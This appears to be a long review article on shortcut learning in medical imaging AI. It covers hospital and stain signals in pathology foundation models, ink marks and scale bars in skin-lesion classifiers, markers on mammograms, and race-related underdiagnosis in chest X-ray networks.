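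TCGA's site codes can also mislead researchers. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out that each code stands for one institution and one cancer type, so a hospital that supplied several types has several codes. In a study of many cancers, splitting the data by code may therefore put the same hospital on both sides of the split. Dehkharghanian and colleagues grouped the codes by institution and corrected inconsistent names, but think some duplicates remain.

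Splitting the slides cleanly by hospital makes the test more reliable, but the network can still learn the signatures of its training hospitals and may do worse elsewhere as a result. The split can also hide a real link between tissue and outcome if that link exists at only one hospital.

### Hospital signals in large pretrained models

Most pathology researchers now start from a foundation model, a large network pretrained on many tissue images without diagnostic labels. The model turns each small patch of a slide into a list of numbers called a representation, and the researchers train a simple classifier on these representations. Pretraining favors representations that capture whatever recurs in the images, including a laboratory's stain.

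de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, tested ten of these models on 2,000 TCGA patches from five cancers and five centres. They took the 50 nearest neighbours of every patch and calculated

robustness index = neighbours with the same cancer type / neighbours from the same centre

Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored lowest, at 0.74. A simple classifier using Phikon-v2's representations identified the centre with 99.3% accuracy but the cancer type with 83%.

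Some of the same researchers then helped build PathoROB, a public benchmark with about 100,000 patches from 34 centres. According to BIFOLD, a Berlin AI institute involved in the work, 20 foundation models revealed the hospital with 88–98% accuracy. PathoROB has a different robustness index, which counts only the neighbours that pit tissue against hospital:

robustness index = S / (S + H)

where S is the number of neighbours with the same tissue class from another hospital, and H is the number with another class from the same hospital. A score of 1 means that tissue always wins. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) gives the range for the 20 models as 0.463 to 0.877.

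Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, found a flaw in this index. The nearest neighbours of a patch often share both its tissue and its hospital, and the index ignores those. On Camelyon, a set of lymph node slides with and without tumour, only 10% to 46% of patches counted towards the score, depending on the model. They propose a margin that every patch has:

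margin = (d_H − d_S) / (d_H + d_S)

Here d_S and d_H are the average distances to the five nearest patches of type S and type H, respectively. The margin is negative if the patch is closer to different tissue from its own hospital than to the same tissue from other hospitals. The table gives the results on Camelyon for some of the models.

| Model | Accuracy in naming the hospital | PathoROB index | Median margin | Patches with a margin of zero or less |
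|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 0.957 | 0.806 | 0.20 | 12.9% |
| CONCH | 0.954 | 0.662 | 0.20 | 22.5% |
| GenBio-PathFM | 0.927 | 0.842 | 0.19 | 9.2% |
| UNI2-h | 0.986 | 0.515 | 0.04 | 37.0% |
| UNI | 0.999 | 0.108 | −0.03 | 65.1% |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.999 | 0.019 | −0.21 | 93.2% |
| Hibou-L | 1.000 | 0.013 | −0.44 | 99.3% |
| DINOv2-B (not a pathology model) | 0.912 | 0.561 | 0.05 | 34.5% |

Whether representations group slides more by hospital than by tissue depends on the model and the task. Seven of the 20 pathology models had a negative median margin on Camelyon, compared with one on a TCGA set and none on a set of oesophageal cancer slides. But every model had some patches with negative margins in all three sets, and even the best models' representations kept enough information to identify the hospital.

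DINOv2-B, which was trained on ordinary photographs, had a higher PathoROB robustness index on Camelyon than 12 of the 20 pathology models. But it was also the worst at telling tumour from normal tissue, so a high robustness score alone is not a good enough reason to choose a model.

### Models that do better

BIFOLD reports that larger models trained on more varied data and models trained on images and text together did best on PathoROB. Size seems to help only up to a point. *The Good, the Bad, and the Brittle* (Yajnik, Asif and Minhas, 2026) compared twelve foundation models and found that medium-sized ones such as Virchow2 withstood image changes at least as well as larger ones. *Atlas 2* (2026) rates its own models as the most robust, but Aignostics, one of their developers, also helped create PathoROB, so an independent comparison would be stronger evidence.

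Further training can improve existing models. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* used slides of 46 tissue types in 13 stains, each scanned on seven machines. The training made representations of the same spot under different conditions more similar, and representations of different spots less similar. Seven models had average PathoROB indices between 0.47 and 0.86 before the training and between 0.84 and 0.91 after it. The scores after training may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers also used PathoROB to choose which version of each model to keep. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026) reports a similar gain for ten models, from 0.72 to 0.87 on average.

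In *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a general-purpose AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, describe the cells and tissue structure without mentioning colour or brightness, then converted the text into numbers. A classifier using these numbers could identify which of two Dutch hospitals a Camelyon patch came from with 62% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. With seven pathology models, accuracy was at least 99.8%. When the descriptions also covered the stain, the hospital became much easier to identify.

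### Do hospital signals cause diagnostic errors?

De Jong and colleagues provide the most direct evidence of errors. They examined breast and colon cancer patches that a nearest-neighbour classifier had got wrong. All five centres had supplied both cancers in equal numbers. If the centre made no difference, a fifth of the misleading neighbours would have come from the patch's own centre. With Phikon-v2, the nearest misleading neighbour came from that centre in more than 95% of cases. The hospital signal can therefore cause errors even if it is not correlated with the diagnosis.

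This type of classifier uses only distances, whereas others can learn to ignore irrelevant parts of the representation. De Jong and colleagues found that logistic regression, a simple trained classifier, tended to fail on the same patches. But an ambiguous patch would be hard for both classifiers, so this is weak evidence that the hospital a patch came from also contributed to logistic regression's errors.

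Errors become severe when hospital and diagnosis are correlated in training. Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on Camelyon with all the normal tissue from one hospital and all the tumour tissue from the other, then reversed the pairing for the test. The AUC of the pathology models fell to almost zero, as it did for the photoacoustic scanners. Stain normalisation helped but did not solve the problem. The text-based model's AUC stayed near 1, though it also fell on lung cancer slides. These tests used only 56 lymph node slides and 30 lung slides.

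In a less extreme test, Grisi and colleagues gradually strengthened the correlation. Models with higher median margins lost less accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 on hospitals in the training data and 0.64 to 0.85 on new ones. BIFOLD describes one such failure, in which a model confidently classified a clearly malignant patch as normal because it came from a hospital the model associated with healthy tissue.

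*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology* reports that some foundation models performed well despite controlled changes of stain and scanner on slides of soft tissue tumours. They did especially well when their training included a few slides with varied stains.

Most of these studies used small patches, but pathologists diagnose from whole slides. Grisi and colleagues also tested four whole-slide models on 1,000 prostate biopsies from two centres, and three of the models had negative median margins. *HERO* (2026) notes that tests of whole-slide robustness on real prognostic tasks across institutions are still missing. None of these studies documents a patient misdiagnosed because of a hospital signal.

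### Differences between the patients

Hospitals treat different patients, and one that sees more advanced tumours should produce different-looking slides. When a model groups a hospital's slides together, the grouping may therefore reflect real biology. De Jong and colleagues partly accept this argument. They doubt that anyone can remove information about the hospital from a finished representation without also removing medical information, because the two probably overlap.

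Patient differences cannot explain the whole signal, however, because the fine-tuning study compared slides of the same tissue and still found an effect. Before the extra training, the seven models picked out the matching spot from 256 candidates in 75% to 98% of cases when only the scanner had changed, so the scanner alone altered the representations. When the stain changed, they succeeded in 56% to 83% of cases. Part of this larger drop occurs because each stain needs its own slice, and neighbouring slices don't contain exactly the same cells.

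Howard and colleagues tried to predict the hospital from clinical data alone, such as age, ancestry, stage and tumour subtype. The AUC averaged 0.623, far below the result from images, although it reached 0.781 for colorectal cancer. Tumours can also differ in ways that clinical data do not record, so these results do not set an upper limit on how much biological differences help to identify the hospital from images.

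They also simulated a second hospital by taking 69 breast cancer slides from Pittsburgh and raising the hue, saturation and brightness of 23 of them by up to 5%. A network identified the 23 perfectly, and still had an AUC of 0.934 after greyscale normalisation. Once the stain differed, adding a biological difference (hormone receptor status) had little further effect. The simulation shows that a small stain difference is enough to identify a hospital, but it doesn't measure how much of the signal in TCGA comes from stain. Few studies could settle that, because researchers rarely link a change in performance to a measured property of the stain, as Schoenpflug, van den Berg and colleagues (2026) point out in *A protocol for evaluating robustness to H&E staining variation in computational pathology models*.

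I think most of the hospital signal is technical, with a biological part that varies by cancer. Even the biological part can cause a network to make errors at a new hospital, as the difference in pneumonia rates did with chest X-rays.

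## Skin lesions and mammograms: marks that staff add to the image

Photographs of skin lesions reflect doctors' judgement even before anyone labels them. Doctors choose which moles to measure, whereas laboratories stain every slide regardless of diagnosis. A ruler in a photograph is therefore a sign that the lesion worried someone. Doctors also draw around lesions in surgical ink before removing them, and they may take more care over focus and lighting when a lesion looks suspicious.

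These marks introduce observer bias into the image, and accurate labels do not prevent it. Even if a biopsy determines every diagnosis, a network that relies on the marks has learned to repeat the doctor's opinion, so it cannot give that doctor an independent second opinion.

Marks could matter even in a dataset without benign lesions. *Discrimination Between Invasive and In Situ Melanomas Using Clinical Close-Up Images* kept photographs with surgical markings because all its lesions needed removal anyway, but it acknowledges a theoretical risk that doctors outline thicker melanomas more often.

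### Ink on the same moles

In *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested a network approved as a medical device in Europe and trained on more than 120,000 dermoscope images. They photographed 107 benign moles and 23 melanomas both with and without marks in gentian violet, a surgical ink. They also cropped the images by hand to remove the ink. The counts in the table are calculated from the published percentages.

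| Images | Melanomas detected (of 23) | Moles wrongly flagged (of 107) | Specificity | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 84.1% | 0.969 |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 45.8% | 0.922 |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 | 97.2% | 0.993 |

The lesions were the same with and without ink, so differences between patients cannot explain the change. With ink, the share of the network's flagged lesions that were melanomas fell from 56% to 28%. The AUC fell much less than the specificity because the ink raised the scores of melanomas as well as moles.

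The cropped images produced 3 false positives, compared with about 17 for the unmarked images, so removing the ink does not fully explain the improvement. Cropping also removes the surrounding skin and makes the lesion fill more of the frame, and either change could have helped.

Heat maps linked the false positives to the blue marks. Winkler and colleagues suggest that ink may have been more common on the melanomas in the training images. That is plausible, but testing a finished product can show only that it reacts to ink, not why.

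### Scale bars from six manufacturers

Some of the same researchers then tested scale bars, the small printed rulers that show a lesion's size. In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance* (Winkler, Sies and colleagues, 2021), they digitally added bars from six manufacturers to images of 107 moles and 23 melanomas. The rest of each image stayed the same, so this experiment isolates the effect of the mark better than the ink experiment, which needed a second photograph. The network they tested, Moleanalyzer-pro, was trained on more than 150,000 images and is an approved product of the German company FotoFinder.

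Without a bar, the network detected 20 of the melanomas and wrongly flagged 13 of the 107 moles. Four of the six bars lowered its specificity to between 0% and 43.9%, so it flagged between 60 and all 107 of the moles. Sensitivity did not change significantly and never rose above 95.7%, which means that the network missed at least one melanoma even with the bar that made it flag every mole.

Two bars also significantly lowered the AUC, to 0.520 and 0.848. A learned link between scale bars and melanoma would not explain this by itself, because a mark present in every image should not change the ranking of the scores unless it pushes nearly all of them to the top of the scale. The AUC of 0.520 suggests that the bar also disrupted how the network processed the lesion. Networks can fail on an unfamiliar object even if it was never associated with the disease, so these results do not prove that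 scale bars were more common in the training images of melanomas than in those of other lesions.

### The story of the ruler

A better-known story is that a network learned to diagnose cancer from rulers in the images. It comes from Stanford University, where researchers trained a network on nearly 130,000 skin images and compared it with 21 dermatologists in a 2017 *Nature* article. People usually cite *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018) for the ruler story. It is a three-page commentary on two letters about automated diagnosis.

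Roberto Novoa, a dermatologist who co-wrote the Stanford study, also described the problem in Dermatology Times' *The artificial brain as doctor*, as an example of how bias can enter a dataset. He said the algorithm was "more likely to call it cancer" when an image contained a ruler, because images with rulers in the Stanford dataset were more often malignant. He did not say how many images had rulers or how much a ruler raised the score. The team had measured the network's accuracy on lesions with biopsy results, where its AUC was at least 0.91 on each of three tasks.

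Later versions of the story make stronger claims. Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels*, for example, reports that researchers discovered a skin cancer network was actually "looking for the presence of a ruler". If this means that the network ignored the lesions, it is unlikely. A classifier that used only the presence of a mark would have an AUC of 0.5 plus half the difference between the mark's rates in the two classes. For that AUC to reach 0.91, rulers would have to be 82 percentage points more common in malignant images than in benign ones, for example 90% against 8%. Novoa knew the data, so his remark is good evidence that the ruler influenced the Stanford network, but it does not show how much.

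### Classifying images with the lesion removed

Instead of adding marks, a Brazilian group removed the lesion. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, used 2,594 images from the ISIC Archive, a public collection from several clinical centres, and 872 from the Interactive Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection. They trained and tested networks on four versions of the images:

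1. The whole image.
2. The image with the lesion blacked out, so that its outline remained visible.
3. The image with a black rectangle over the lesion, which hid the outline but still indicated the size.
4. The image with a rectangle of at least 250 by 250 pixels in a frame of 299 by 299, which covered about 70% of the picture and hid most differences in size.

In a follow-up study, *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020) also replaced everything around the lesion with the average of the training images. The table gives the AUCs from both experiments.

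| Version | ISIC | Trained on ISIC, tested on Atlas | ISIC, surroundings replaced | Trained on ISIC, tested on Atlas, surroundings replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 0.863 | 0.835 | 0.815 | 0.771 |
| Lesion blacked out | 0.773 | 0.723 | 0.727 | 0.690 |
| Rectangle over lesion | 0.771 | 0.713 | 0.670 | 0.672 |
| Large rectangle | 0.711 | 0.715 | 0.598 | 0.641 |

With the large rectangle, the network still reached an AUC of 0.711 on ISIC. Bissoto and colleagues compare this with 0.67 for 157 German dermatologists who saw complete images, but the comparison is rough because the dermatologists saw a different set of 100 images. Completely black images gave an AUC of 0.50, as expected by chance.

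The last two columns help explain the result. With the surroundings replaced as well, the images could differ in little except the position of the rectangle and, for large lesions, its size. These differences gave an AUC of 0.598 on ISIC. The rest of the 0.711 must come from the visible edges of the picture.

Those edges may contain real medical information. The 2019 paper calls this unlikely, because the standard diagnostic checklists for melanoma use only the lesion. But dermatologists also look for sun damage and other pigmented spots on the nearby skin, and the 2020 paper acknowledges that the skin around a lesion may provide legitimate context. The edges were also about as useful on the Atlas, with an AUC of 0.715. Both collections may share a bias, or the skin may be informative, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. It does show that a network can score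 respectably on these datasets without seeing the lesion.

### Seven suspects

To find the cause, Bissoto and colleagues labelled every image by hand for seven artefacts: dark corners, hair, gel borders, gel bubbles, rulers, ink and patches stuck to the skin. Only some of these reflect a doctor's suspicion, since hair comes from the patient and dark corners come from the optics.

Networks detected all seven artefacts easily. On ISIC, the AUC ranged from 0.853 for gel bubbles to 0.982 for rulers and patches, and the AUC for rulers was still 0.881 when a box hid 90% of the picture. But the correlations between the artefacts and malignancy were modest, so a ruler in these images was not very useful for predicting cancer. This is another reason to doubt the strong version of the Stanford story.

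Bissoto and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true. A network might combine many weak associations into a strong one, or it might use differences in equipment or procedure that people cannot see. They think the second is more likely to be the main cause. Neither has been tested directly, but the second fits the findings on scanners and tissue slides, where networks identified the source from traces spread through the whole image.

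### Why cropping is not enough

Researchers can crop out ink marks and rulers, but a camera's colour balance, sharpness, noise and file compression affect every pixel, including those of the lesion. Suppose a family doctor photographs ordinary moles with a phone and sends suspicious ones to a specialist, who uses a dermoscope. Even if every image is cropped to the lesion, a network can still distinguish phone images from dermoscope images and use the difference to predict cancer. It can also use differences in focus and lighting that arise because a worried doctor takes extra care over the photograph.

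Hair, gel bubbles and rulers often lie on top of the lesion. Cropping by hand can also add bias if the person doing it leaves more skin around lesions that look suspicious.

Removing the surroundings may also remove useful information. In the table above, replacing them lowered the AUC for whole lesions on the Atlas from 0.835 to 0.771. Part of this drop may come from errors in the lesion outlines, which software drew for the Atlas.

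Bissoto and colleagues therefore tried to make the network ignore the artefacts, with a method called Learning Not to Learn. Seven small classifiers each learned to detect one artefact from the network's internal features. The training program reversed the feedback from these classifiers before passing it to the shared part of the network, so that the features became less useful for detecting artefacts while the network continued learning to diagnose lesions.

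As a hard test, they built "trap sets", in which the artefacts were associated with one diagnosis in training and the other in testing. The table gives the AUCs for ResNet18, the only network on which they tried all three approaches. The clinical photographs in the last column were taken without a dermoscope.

| Training | Trap test | Atlas, dermoscope | Atlas, clinical photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
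| Unchanged | 0.447 | 0.722 | 0.658 |
| Surroundings replaced | 0.624 | 0.705 | not tested |
| Learning Not to Learn | 0.514 | 0.760 | 0.682 |

The method helped somewhat on the Atlas, but the network still performed close to chance on the trap test. Adding more training images, with artefact labels predicted by software, did not help, and neither did deeper artefact classifiers. The researchers conclude that such methods are not ready for skin lesions. Even a perfect version would remove only labelled artefacts, and the researchers favour the explanation that the important ones are invisible.

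### Circles and triangles on mammograms

Staff add marks to mammograms for better-defined reasons. They stick small X-ray-blocking markers on the skin, using a circle for a mole and a triangle for a lump that someone has felt. A triangle in the image therefore indicates a clinical finding, much as a chest drain in an X-ray indicates a treatment.

Schueppert, Glocker and Roschewitz (2024), in *Radio-Opaque Artefacts in Digital Mammography*, studied both markers in EMBED, a public American collection. They labelled 22,012 images by hand and found circles in 4,905 (22%, though the paper's text gives 23%) and triangles in 1,186 (5%). These rates are higher than in EMBED as a whole because they deliberately looked for more examples. They then trained a detector, which had an average AUC of 0.993, and applied it to all 398,458 images.

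The table divides those images into normal images and images with any finding, benign or malignant. The ratio, calculated from the published counts, is the rate among images with a finding divided by the rate among normal images. The last column gives the AUC of a network that Schueppert and colleagues trained to distinguish the two groups. They left out spot compression, in which a small plate presses on a suspicious area for a closer view.

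| Artefact | Normal images | Images with a finding | Ratio | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.5% | 59.5% | 0.7 | 0.86 |
| Circle | 10.5% | 7.4% | 0.7 | 0.86 |
| Triangle | 1.3% | 7.7% | 6.2 | 0.79 |
| Breast implant | 3.0% | 2.2% | 0.7 | 0.72 |
| Pacemaker or similar device | 0.3% | 0.3% | 1.2 | 0.83 |
| Spot compression | 2.2% | 28.2% | 12.6 | left out |

The odds of a finding are about six times as high when the image has a triangle. Because triangles are rare, a model that used nothing else would have an AUC of only 0.53. Learning this shortcut would therefore hardly change a network's overall AUC, but it could have a large effect on a woman whose image has a triangle.

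The results fit that concern. Schueppert and colleagues chose a single threshold that made sensitivity and specificity equal across all images. At that threshold, the network classified images with triangles as positive almost regardless of whether they were normal. Circles, which are also small markers on the skin, did not lower its AUC. This suggests that the triangle's association with findings matters more than the presence of a foreign object, although the network had also seen many more circles in training.

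Low specificity on images with triangles does not prove that the network used the triangles as a shortcut. Specificity was also low on images with implants, but implants were slightly less common among images with a finding, so a network using them as a shortcut should have given those images lower scores. Implants probably caused errors by hiding tissue or making the image unlike most of the training images. Some of the errors with triangles could have a similar cause, or could arise because breasts with a lump are harder to classify. The ink study avoided this uncertainty by photographing the same lesions twice, whereas Schueppert and colleagues had to compare different women.

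The triangle can be a legitimate clue, since a lump is a good reason to suspect cancer. But the radiologist already knows about the lump, and the network would not have this clue at a clinic that does not use the markers.

### Newer skin models

Skin networks still lose accuracy when the camera changes. *Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* (Shakir, Al-Imareen and colleagues, October 2026) describes a system that sorts lesions into four classes. It was developed on two collections, HAM10000 and Derm7pt, and tested on PAD-UFES-20, a set of smartphone photographs. The macro-F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity and counts each class equally, fell from 74.3% to 54.9% on average over five training runs. As with the ink, the system's classifications worsened more than its ranking of lesions, as measured by the AUC.

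The patients and clinics changed along with the camera, so the drop does not measure the effect of the camera alone or how much any marks contributed. Patient information such as age helps here because it does not depend on the camera. Shakir and colleagues found that the clinical data they added to the images contributed substantially to performance on the smartphone set.

Recent work on reducing bias in skin models often concerns patient groups. In *The Impact of Bias Mitigation on Fairness and Accuracy*, Rocha and Krohling (2026) combined image-based predictions with clinical data and tried corrections before, during and after training. On PAD-UFES-20, their best model had a balanced accuracy of 0.83, and its rate of cancer predictions differed by only 0.005 between the sexes and 0.058 between skin types. Corrections after training worked consistently across their three datasets.

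This approach would be difficult to apply to marks. Sex is usually in the patient's record, but someone would first have to label each image for rulers and ink. The goal should also change from equal prediction rates to equal scores for the same lesion with and without the mark, because the lesions doctors mark are more often cancerous.

The ink and scale-bar studies tested whether models react to marks, but on products from 2018 to 2021. The 2026 results do not show whether newer models still do. Some may, because developers still train on old public collections such as HAM10000, and ordinary training still reinforces any clue that lowers the loss. A manufacturer could easily check by digitally adding scale bars to a set of test images and comparing the scores before and after.

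## X-ray settings, patient race and missed diagnoses

Neural networks can recognise a patient's race from an X-ray, as Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues found in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022). Radiologists cannot, so researchers cannot find and remove the traces of race as they would a ruler or an ink mark. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* (2021), Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues found that networks more often classified ill patients as healthy if they were Black.

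The two findings raised the suspicion that diagnostic networks use race as a shortcut. Both could also arise because staff X-ray different groups differently, or because the groups differ in age and illness.

### Recognising race from images

Gichoya and colleagues used patients' self-reported race, which they treated as a social category, not a biological one. Their chest X-rays came from MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert and a private collection at Emory University in Atlanta. For chest X-rays, the table gives the range over Asian, Black and White patients at the three hospitals. The other rows are for distinguishing Black from White patients.

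| Images | Internal AUC | External AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.969–0.992 | 0.914–0.983 |
| Chest CT scans | 0.96 | 0.87 and 0.90 |
| Neck X-rays | 0.91 | not tested |
| Hand X-rays | 0.87 or 0.91 (the paper gives both) | not tested |
| Mammograms | 0.81 | not tested |

The researchers then looked for something simpler that could explain these results. They predicted race from other information about the patients, without the images.

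| Information used | AUC |
|---|---|
| Body mass index | 0.55 |
| Disease labels | 0.61 at most |
| Breast density and age | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | 0.64–0.65 |

None of these predicted race nearly as well as the images did. Bone density was another possible explanation, because Black patients have denser bones on average and dense bone looks brighter on an X-ray. But when the researchers cut off the brightest pixel values, the AUC for Black patients was still about 0.95. It was also above 0.9 among patients whose X-rays showed no disease. After training on a set with equal disease rates in every group, the AUC was only 0.75. This result fits less well with the others, but that set may also have been smaller.

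A high-pass filter removes the broad shapes from an image and leaves only fine texture. Networks still recognised race in images filtered so heavily this way that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. A low-pass filter does the opposite, and lowered the AUC substantially only once the image was badly blurred. In most cases, networks did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole. Added noise lowered the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80.

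Gichoya and colleagues also trained networks on images from a single type of equipment or a single hospital location, and the networks still recognised race. They argue that in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, staff imaged everyone in the same places by the same processes, "presumably independently of race". This is the weakest step in their argument, because the wards and the emergency department at Mount Sinai used different machines, and within any hospital the sickest patients have their X-rays taken in bed.

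Studies of heart images found a less robust signal of race. In *An investigation into the causes of race bias*, networks that recognised race from heart MRI scans relied mainly on regions outside the heart, and cropping the scans tightly reduced their accuracy almost to chance. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* reports that race predictions from heart ultrasound did not transfer well to another institution and seemed to rest on other characteristics that vary with race. The features that make race recognisable may therefore depend on the type of image.

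### Ill patients classified as healthy

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues trained networks to give chest X-rays one or more disease labels or the label "no finding". They defined the underdiagnosis rate of a group as

P(network predicts "no finding" | the image has a disease label, the patient is in the group)

The researchers trained models on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, the NIH images and a combined set of all three, which contained 707,626 images. For each dataset, they used the same threshold for all patients.

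In MIMIC-CXR, the rate of missed diagnoses was higher for women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients with Medicaid, the American public insurance for people on low incomes. It was often higher still for patients who belonged to two of these groups. Hispanic women, for example, had a higher rate than White women. In the NIH images, men and patients over 80 had the highest rates, but the over-80 group was very small.

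Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms, so the network's scores for them were shifted towards "healthy". If the network had simply been less accurate for these groups, it would also have called more of their healthy members ill.

Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, measured the shift for race. They set the threshold so that the network called 20% of all ill patients healthy. It missed about 25% of ill Black patients in MIMIC-CXR and 23% in CheXpert. It missed about 17% of ill Asian patients in MIMIC-CXR, so it did not disadvantage every minority.

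The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of the groups. Suppose a hospital X-rays 1,000 young people, 400 of them ill, and 1,000 old people, 800 of them ill. The network misses 30% of the ill young people and 15% of the ill old people, which is 120 in each group. It correctly clears 480 healthy young people but only 120 healthy old people. Of the 600 young people it calls healthy, 120 are ill (20%), compared with 120 of the 240 old people (50%). The young have the higher underdiagnosis rate, but a "no finding" is more often wrong for the old. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found a reversal of this kind for both age and sex. They consider underdiagnosis the more important measure where a network is used to decide who sees a doctor first, because a patient wrongly called healthy has to wait.

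The race comparison has two further weaknesses. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had race data only for MIMIC-CXR, and they say the hospital recorded race only for patients admitted to intensive care. Software also extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, so any underdiagnosis by the radiologists would be in both the training and test labels.

### Patients who stand and patients in bed

In 2024, Lotter examined whether the way staff take X-rays contributes to both race recognition and missed diagnoses. According to *RadDiff* (2026), Lotter found that differences in how X-rays are taken make some racial groups appear less abnormal to a network. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) also names the X-ray view as a major contributor to race recognition.

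The view used for a chest X-ray depends on how ill the patient is. Patients who can stand usually have a posteroanterior (PA) image, taken from behind, while patients in bed usually have an anteroposterior (AP) image, taken from the front. *Projection-Related Bias in the Detection of Thoracic Abnormalities* notes that AP images are often less sharp and make the heart look larger.

The supplement of *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* (2023) gives the number of images of each type by race.

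| Group | AP images | PA images | Share of PA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | 5,136 | 2,625 | 33.9% |
| Black | 16,015 | 7,232 | 31.1% |
| Asian | 3,757 | 1,450 | 27.8% |
| White | 79,752 | 25,292 | 24.1% |

This difference could lead to unequal errors even if a network ignored race. AP images come from sicker patients, so a network is likely to give them higher disease scores. An ill patient who can stand for a PA image is then more likely to score below a shared threshold, and a group with more PA images will have more missed diagnoses. Setting a separate threshold for each view should reduce the gap without the hospital needing to know anyone's race. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) report in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* that Lotter reduced the gap between racial groups this way.

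The counts also suggest a limit to how much the view can explain. A model given only the view would tell Black from White patients with an AUC of about 0.54, far below the 0.98 that networks reach. If a network missed 15% of ill patients on AP images and 30% on PA images, then with the shares in the table it would miss 18.6% of ill White patients and 19.7% of ill Black patients. This difference of about one percentage point is much smaller than the shifts that Glocker and colleagues measured. The true effect could be larger, since the table counts all images and the mix of views may differ more between racial groups among ill patients. However, the view cannot explain why Asian patients in MIMIC-CXR had a low underdiagnosis rate, because they too have a larger share of PA images than White patients.

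Exposure and image processing might explain part of the rest. *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets* lists three visible features that a network associated with race. The network rated an image as more likely to come from a Black patient when the bones stood out more, when the collarbones lay lower relative to the top of the lungs, and when the upper lungs looked smaller. Anatomy could explain all three, but exposure and processing also affect how clearly bones stand out, and posture and beam angle affect where the collarbones appear.

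*RadDiff* presents software that describes in words how two sets of X-rays differ. The paper applies it to a network trained to recognise race from 15,000 X-rays, and concludes that the network relied largely on non-biological cues. Such descriptions can suggest which cues to test, but only an experiment that changes a cue can establish that the network uses it.

*Drop the shortcuts* comes closer to such an experiment. It distorted the X-rays used for training and testing, which lowered the AUC for predicting race by 17% but for predicting sex by only 0.6%. Predicting race therefore seems to depend on subtler properties of the image than predicting sex does. Differences in exposure or processing could explain this, but so could subtle differences in anatomy.

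Lotfinia and colleagues give the best indication of how much racial difference remains when the view is the same. They built 117 classifiers for 13 chest findings, using nine publicly available networks, and compared racial groups within each hospital. The rate of false alarms differed significantly by race in 114 classifiers, in 102 when they compared only images of the same view, and in 88 when they also compared only patients of similar age. Separate thresholds for AP and PA images are therefore unlikely to remove the whole difference in false alarms. Differences in missed findings were rarely significant, partly because fewer images contain a finding than lack one.

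### Whether a diagnostic network uses race

A network that can recognise race does not necessarily use race to diagnose disease. The preprint of the race-recognition study tested this with a network trained only to detect disease. Every layer except the last was frozen, and a new last layer was trained to predict race. The new layer could predict race, and the preprint concluded that disease networks are likely to incorporate race into their decisions.

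Glocker and colleagues applied the same test to networks that could not have learned race from X-rays. The table gives the AUCs for recognising race in CheXpert.

| What the frozen network had learned | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease, from all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Disease, from White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
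| Nothing (random weights) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

Race could be predicted as accurately from the features of the network trained on photographs as from those of the network trained on X-rays. A high AUC in this test therefore shows only that race can be predicted from a network's features. The last layer of a disease network may give those features no weight, or weight them only for what they indicate about the disease. *Generalisable deep learning method for mammographic density prediction across imaging techniques* found that race could also be predicted from the features of networks that estimate breast density, with an AUC of about 0.8 whether or not their training images included different races.

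Glocker and colleagues preferred three other tests. First, they tested the network trained in Boston on the Stanford images, and the Stanford network on the Boston images. The two hospitals have very different patients, but the error rates shifted in much the same way as before. This suggests that the cause lies more in the test images than in what each network learned.

Second, they resampled the test patients so that the racial groups had similar ages and disease rates. Black patients in CheXpert were five to eight years younger on average than the others, and younger patients tend to look healthier on an X-ray. After resampling, the shift for "no finding" disappeared in CheXpert and shrank considerably in MIMIC-CXR, but the shift for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) remained. The network was also worse at detecting pleural effusion in Black patients in CheXpert, with a lower AUC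 than for the other groups.

Third, Glocker and colleagues trained a network to predict disease, race and sex together. Disease detection did not improve, and the features for disease and race lay mostly in separate directions, whereas one would expect them to overlap if race helped with diagnosis. The researchers found no strong evidence that the disease networks used race, but they acknowledge that plots of these features can miss weak effects and that statistical tests suggested some association.

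The resampling explains part of the gap, but the gap can still harm patients. If a hospital's Black patients are younger and the network misses more disease in young people, it will miss more disease in Black patients. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues argue that underdiagnosis rates should be equal even where disease rates differ. Glocker and colleagues were asking what causes the gap. The cause affects the choice of remedy, because removing race from a network's features would do little about a gap caused by age.

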